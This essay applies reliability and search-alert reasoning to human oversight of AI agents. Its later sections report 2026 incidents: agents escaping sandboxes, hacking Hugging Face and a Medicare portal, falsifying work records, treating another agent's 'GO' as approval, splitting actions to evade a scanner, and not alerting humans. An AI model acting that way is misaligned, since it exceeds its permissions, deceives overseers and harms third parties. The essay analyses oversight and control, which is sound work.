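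Review quality greatly affects how long a fault lasts. If a check-in every 20 hours caught only 13.6 per cent of existing faults, the average delay under the imperfect-review formula would be 137 hours, nearly six days. At 59.6 per cent, it would be about 24 hours. Neither percentage is a forecast for check-ins, because a full review is a different task from answering a prompt. A supervisor can get a better estimate by planting a few harmless mistakes in the work and counting how many the reviewer finds.

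### When the reviewer does not answer

During the glider's check-in in May, Rutgers recorded a countdown to the next dive, with a first reading of 216 seconds. The operator could press one key to resume at once, another to end the mission, or a third to stay at the surface for five more minutes. The countdown implies that the glider dives if nobody presses a key, although the operator resumed the mission before time ran out.

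The log of sbu01 shows a different arrangement. The glider aborted a mission at 05:59 for running over time, and about three minutes later it was on another mission, named "lastgasp". The log does not record whether a person or the glider's own software started it. Two hours after the abort, the glider was staying near one spot, where a boat could find it. It was drifting at the surface 18 metres from its waypoint and would dive once it had drifted 100 metres away.

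A vehicle that gets no answer can resume its mission, hold its position or return home. The best choice depends on the chance, p, that it has a fault a person would have caught. Suppose the next contact is 12 hours away and losing the vehicle would be as bad as losing 5,000 hours of work.

- **Resuming** costs nothing if the vehicle is healthy. If it has a fault, the 12 hours are wasted and it has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, for an expected cost of 512 hours.
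- **Holding** wastes the 12 hours either way. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a ship destroys the vehicle adds another five.
- **Returning home** takes 100 hours, including the relaunch. A faulty vehicle also has a 2 per cent chance of being lost on the way, which brings the cost to 200.

| Default on silence | Expected cost if p = 1% | Expected cost if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Resume | 5 hours | 51 hours |
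| Hold | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Return home | 101 hours | 110 hours |

Resuming loses the least time if the chance of a fault is below about 3.3 per cent; above that, the vehicle should hold. In a busy shipping lane, where the chance of a collision might be 1 in 100, holding would lose 62 hours, so the vehicle should resume unless the chance of a fault exceeded 12 per cent. Returning home makes sense only if the silence is likely to last about three more days, by which time holding would have lost as many hours.

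The vehicle cannot determine p, but it can use its own health data as a rough guide. Operators could tell it to resume after a normal dive, hold after a serious warning, and return after several days without an answer. These rules fail if the vehicle has a fault its sensors cannot detect, so even a vehicle that appears healthy should not keep operating indefinitely without an answer.

### Silence from an AI agent's reviewer

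For an AI agent, resuming means continuing under its standing permissions. Suppose a reviewer misses a check-in at 22:00 and the next one is at 08:00. Holding until then would waste ten hours. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault, and a fault can only spoil the agent's own work, the expected loss from resuming is half an hour, so the agent should continue. If a fault could also do harm equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, the expected loss rises to about 50 hours, and the agent should hold. The right default therefore depends largely on the agent's permissions, because they limit the harm a fault can do.

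Silence should never give an agent more freedom than it already has. If nobody answers a routine check-in, the agent can carry on, but it should treat an unanswered request to delete a database as a refusal. Otherwise it could get permission for anything by asking when nobody is available to answer.

An agent is holding when it has to wait for approval. Of the protections that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares, only approval pauses the agent while a person decides. Pausing is safe but can waste a night. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three sets of proposed code changes in the morning, after it had worked until 5 a.m. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking a person after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If that happened at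 11 p.m., the agent could spend the rest of the night waiting.

The agent can queue the blocked action and do other work while it waits, but it also needs a safe point to pause. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the company with two incomplete copies, so it should finish or reverse the current step before pausing.

Returning home means winding the job down. The agent saves its work and leaves a note of what is unfinished. Other software then withdraws the agent's access and shuts down any computers rented for the job. If the agent has changed a live system, it may also need to be restored to the version a person last approved. The newer work should stay in a separate copy, since a reviewer who missed the check-in because of illness may still want it.

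For the billing software, the supervisor could write the whole rule in advance. After one missed check-in, the agent may go on writing code and running tests but may not touch customer data. After a second, it pauses and other software alerts a colleague. If nobody has answered within 24 hours of the first missed check-in, the job winds down. The colleague needs enough information and authority to make a decision, or the alert will also go unanswered.

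### When the agent does not report

An agent can also go silent, and its supervisor then has to decide how worried to be. Crewed submarines may be out of contact for long periods in normal service, so navies commonly use three alert stages to decide how to respond to silence. SUBLOOK begins when a submarine's safety is in doubt, often because a report is overdue. SUBMISS means the submarine is missing, and SUBSUNK means it has sunk or probably has. Each stage commits more people and equipment than the last.

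The Argentine submarine ARA *San Juan* last made contact on 15 November 2017, with 44 people on board. The crew had reported that seawater had entered through the snorkel and short-circuited the batteries. The navy announced a search two days later. At first it thought the submarine might only have a communications problem, in which case the crew's orders were to surface. If the submarine was stuck underwater, the crew had air for about a week.

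Several failed satellite calls seemed at first to have come from the submarine, but later proved unrelated. Underwater listening stations that monitor for nuclear tests provided more useful evidence. They had recorded a sound consistent with an explosion near the submarine's last known position, hours after its last contact, but the navy didn't make this public until about a week later. The navy ended the rescue effort on 30 November. A private search company found the wreck a year later, at a depth of about 900 metres.

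A faster search would almost certainly not have saved the crew. But the procedure exists for accidents that people can survive for a few days, and nobody on shore could tell at first whether this was one of them, so the alert begins when a report is missed, without waiting for evidence of an accident. The listening stations also show why it helps to look early for records from sources other than the silent vessel.

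Someone who supervises an AI agent can prepare similar stages:

| Stage | Overdue submarine | AI agent that misses a report |
|---|---|---|
| Report overdue | Try every channel; ask ships and ports | Check whether the program is running and whether its records are still growing |
| Missing | Search the planned route; put rescue teams on alert | Suspend its access to outside systems; call a second person |
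| Presumed lost | Begin a full rescue | Stop the program from outside; keep its records; inspect everything it could have changed |

The time allowed for each stage should depend on what the agent could do in the meantime. If it can send payments, ten minutes without a report may be enough reason to suspend its access. If it works on a copy of some files with no network connection, the supervisor can reasonably wait until morning. Most missed reports will have an ordinary explanation, such as an expired password or a full disk, so the early steps need to take little effort and be easy to reverse, or people will learn to put them off.

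## Where AI agents differ from undersea vehicles

Rescuers looking for an overdue submarine are searching for one slow vessel in an area they can narrow down. An AI agent that misses a report may be one of hundreds, and it may already have reached computers its supervisor doesn't know about. But a supervisor can watch an agent continuously, which no pilot can do with an undersea glider. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provide evidence on both points.

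### Two break-ins and how long they went unnoticed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the sandboxes on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's staff began investigating after an alert on 19 July, and the next day they identified their own agents as the likely source.

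OpenAI found the other break-in later, even though it had happened first. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI found this only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, reports that the company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

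| Event | Began | OpenAI staff learned of it | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave notes for one another on a shared service | 12 May | About 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| Agents gain administrator access to that service | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| An agent opens non-public Medicare files | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 55 days |

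Much of the trouble came after people had noticed signs of it. One team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the tests and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took the service offline and closed the holes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

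The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signals as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

The Medicare case had further delays. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, at least 29 days after its own staff learned of the break-in. The email went to an inbox that the agency checks daily, but nobody picked it up until Friday afternoon, about 35 hours later. Staff began to verify the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, nearly three months after the break-in. Checking the inbox every hour would have saved a few days at most.

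The harm appears to have been small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister was angrier about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

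Neither incident tested a check-in schedule. OpenAI relied on sandboxes to contain the agents and on security tools to raise the alarm, and it attributes the delays to gaps in containment, monitoring and escalation. Its accounts don't mention scheduled human reviews, so it would be wrong to treat nine days as the result of a check-in interval and use it in the square-root rule. The incidents do show how long a serious fault can last when nobody has arranged to look for it.

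### Speed

An Autosub covers about 60 km in a day, so its pilots have time to think between contacts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) illustrates how quickly software agents can act. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined it and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly 560 an hour.

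The square-root rule indicates what speed does to a schedule. In the original example, the best interval was 20 hours for a half-hour review, with one fault every 400 hours. Suppose the agent works ten times as fast, with the same chance of a fault at each step. Faults now arrive ten times as often and each spoils ten times as much work per hour. If the agent keeps working during the review, the cost of a check-in is still half an hour of the reviewer's time, and the best interval becomes:

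T* = √(2c/(10λ × 10d)) = 20/10 = 2 hours

The share of work lost is still 5 per cent, so the reviews are as worthwhile as before. But the reviewer now spends half an hour of every two hours on one agent, day and night. At forty times the original speed, a review is due every half hour, so the reviewer never stops. These figures leave out the extra work the reviewer would have to read.

A supervisor who can't give that much attention has to lower λ or d by narrowing the agent's permissions or adding an automatic monitor. Speed is the difference that most weakens the comparison with vehicles, because a human reviewer doesn't get faster when the agent does.

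### Many agents and shared faults

Copies of an AI agent can all fail at once, whereas a pilot who loses a glider usually loses only that one. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent, each with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong overnight. If the faults are independent, one agent goes wrong on average, and more than five rarely do. If all the faults come from a single cause, such as a flaw in the model or an ambiguous instruction, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 go wrong together, which could be ruinous.

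But shared faults are easier to find by sampling. A reviewer who examines five of the 100 agents has only a 5 per cent chance of picking the one with an independent fault, whereas a shared fault is present in all five. However, a reviewer who doesn't recognise the shared fault in the first agent will probably miss it in the other four.

Hundreds of the July agents got stuck on their tests in the same way and looked for the same way out. Most ran on one internal research model, but agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined in. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many were impossible because of errors that the test's developers had not noticed.

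The agents also changed one another's behaviour. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and stopped. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. The Autosub's control plan also had a "go" command, but it came from a person. If agents can message one another, approval has to come through a channel that only people can use. Otherwise, an agent may accept approval from another agent.

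METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agent runs had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. Someone who reviewed each agent's work separately could easily have missed that. A reviewer overseeing a group of agents also has to read the messages between them.

Some agents refused to take part, but the office of US congressman Greg Casar pointed out to OpenAI that none of the 1,200 agents alerted a human. Triggered contact that relies on the agents to start it would have failed here.

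### Reach without a battery

However badly an Autosub malfunctions, after a day it is still within about 60 km of its last known position, give or take the current, and its battery eventually runs out. An AI agent with a route to the internet has no such limit on where it can act. The July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took over an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. The agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to a company on the other side of the world.

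Only software keeps an AI agent within its limits, and how well it does so depends partly on how long the agent keeps trying to get past it. For example, OpenAI told an internal model to post its result from a public contest only to an internal Slack channel. The contest was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which were to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model took an hour to find a hole in its sandbox. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

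Hamilton's analysis of time horizons suggested that an agent's fault rate falls as a task goes on, but the rate of attempts to get around a limit may rise. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the July incident, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they used more. An agent that has made no progress for hours may be more dangerous than one that has just started, so a supervisor should limit how long it can stay stuck before it must stop and ask. OpenAI is now training its models to report that a task is broken or to stop safely. This would help if it works, but a timer run by other software doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

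### Agents that recognise a test

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas a faulty compass on an undersea vehicle gives the same reading whether or not an engineer is looking at it. A good result in a review may therefore be weak evidence of how an AI model ordinarily behaves.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one ordinary run out of 100, but in only one out of 1,000 when it recognises a test. It would have a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 such tests in a row, compared with 5 per cent if it behaved as it does in ordinary work. A supervisor who saw 300 clean tests would reasonably conclude that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, which would be false for the agent's ordinary work.

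The July agents reasoned a great deal about how the tests would be scored. METR reports that they believed, wrongly, that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsification, all of it on a small scale. A human reviewer would rely on the same kind of record, though these findings are not direct evidence of how agents treat human reviewers.

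An agent could mislead a reviewer more easily with periodic check-ins than with unannounced ones, because an agent that knows the schedule could behave well only shortly before each review. The reviewer can reduce this risk by waiting until the agent has finished its ordinary work before choosing which stretch to examine, and by using records the agent cannot alter.

### Watching all the time

Seawater limits communication with undersea vehicles, but OpenAI had no comparable barrier to observing its agents. The agents ran on the company's own computers, which recorded their actions and written reasoning throughout. People chose how often to check these records, and software could have checked them continuously.

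OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The actual warning came six days after the attack ended. METR did not check OpenAI's estimate, and the company made it after it knew what to look for.

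OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or testing. Guidance from Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), also recommends live monitoring, alerts, logs and a way to halt agents. The agency published it on 24 July, seven weeks before OpenAI told the government about the Medicare break-in.

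Even with continuous monitoring, people still have to judge the alerts. If 1,200 agents each take 3,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000, it produces 360 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 180 hours of staff time a day. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more real faults.

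For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default has no effect if the responder never answers the page. OpenAI says it eventually wants software to shut down the worst cases automatically, which would work even when nobody responds but would also stop some healthy runs.

A monitor may also notice a fault late if it waits for something to look broken. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the gap between the original error and the visible symptom was typically about two thirds of the run. To catch errors earlier, a monitor needs to compare the agent's assumptions with outside evidence while the work still looks normal.

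### A model that OpenAI paused and brought back

The model that posted its contest result in public was part of a longer experiment. OpenAI had built it to work alone for very long periods, and announced around May that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company gave some staff monitored access, then paused it after seeing behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

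In one case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing as a series of steps that each looked acceptable alone. It wrote openly, in comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner. A person reading those comments would have understood immediately what it was doing, but the scanner examined only one action at a time.

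OpenAI therefore built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. If the actions appear to be leading the agent past a limit or against an instruction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm is false. The company also built new tests from failures it had seen and gave users a better view of long sessions. It found that its models had become worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better.

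Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, but it gives no figures. It judged everything they missed to be minor. One of the missed cases was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end, and it did no harm only because it timed out. That case looks more serious when judged by what could have happened.

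OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. On the same day, its security staff were linking other agents to the attack on Hugging Face. This doesn't contradict the account, because the attack came from tests that did not have the monitoring. But a monitor that works in one part of a company does not protect runs in another part, so a supervisor should ask which runs it covers before asking how good it is.

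### Stopping, replaying and restoring

The Autosub's pilots have to wait until it surfaces to stop it, but a supervisor can pause an AI agent in seconds if they know where every copy is running. OpenAI began stopping the July tests soon after it investigated the alert. By then the agents had created administrator accounts, and staff removed 22 of these accounts in the early hours of 20 July. By 23 July the company had reports that everything running on that family of models had shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use.

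An AI agent's records are also more useful than a vehicle's, because developers can restart the agent from an earlier point with different instructions or safeguards and compare the results. Engineers can examine a vehicle's log after a voyage, but they can't send it through the same water again. Replays are imperfect, since the model's output is partly random and developers may not be able to rebuild the agent's surroundings exactly. One successful replay doesn't prove that a fix works, so it makes sense to run several.

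Records can also show that a report did not come from the agents. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer who read only the answer would have thought the agents had finished.

Restoring a saved state is often easier for an AI agent than for a vehicle, because the agent's files and instructions are data that can be copied. But this restores only what was copied. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Restoring one agent to an earlier state would have left that material in place for the next.

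### Effects that remain outside

Effects on other people's systems are the hardest to reverse, and publication is the clearest example. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public contest entry, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The leak probably helped everyone except OpenAI, but withdrawal would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a customer's medical history.

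The same applies to information that an agent has copied. The July agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and one agent put rows from a private dataset into a public one. The owners can replace a stolen password or delete a public copy, but they cannot make anyone forget what was in it. Money may be recoverable if the recipient cooperates. Even when the damage can be repaired, the repair takes time, much of it from other organisations. After the Medicare break-in, for example, the Australian government set up a taskforce and carried out a rapid review.

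An undersea vehicle can also do permanent harm, for instance by hitting a boat, but it has few ways to do so, and its planners can choose an empty stretch of sea. An agent with internet access can easily reach systems and data that belong to other people.

### Whether human check-ins become a formality

Some of this evidence supports the view that human check-ins will become a formality. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of computing to study less than a week of agent activity, and they still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. An ordinary reviewer with an hour could not read it all. OpenAI says that safeguards have to operate at the speed of the agents. When people at OpenAI looked at the activity on 27 June, they let it continue.

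The argument for check-ins is that a monitor can't make every decision. The model that posted to GitHub had conflicting instructions from its users and from the contest, and a two-minute question would have settled which to follow. A monitor can stop a run that crosses a limit, but someone has to set the limit and decide whether the goal is still worth pursuing and whether to restart. These decisions don't have to be made at machine speed. OpenAI's response to the incident includes clearer rules on who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

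Human review could also have been fast enough in July, because the agents needed days to organise the attack on Hugging Face, even though each of them acted in seconds. The main message board appeared on the evening of 8 July and the attack began on 11 July. Someone who read a sample of the board each morning would have had at least two chances to stop the tests before the attack. This is clearer in hindsight, as few people at OpenAI knew that such a board could exist.

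The sceptics are right that a supervisor who relies on a daily review to catch a fast agent's mistakes will catch many of them too late. That job should be left mainly to automatic monitors. The sceptics are less convincing about goals and permissions, because faster monitoring doesn't tell anyone what the agent ought to be doing. The risk with permissions is that people renew them without knowing enough. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, the people responsible had closed the known holes but did not understand what another team had seen in May. Permissions that expire at each check-in would have forced somebody to make a fresh decision that day. To decide well, that person would have needed every alert and incident report since the tests began, and the authority to keep the tests switched off.
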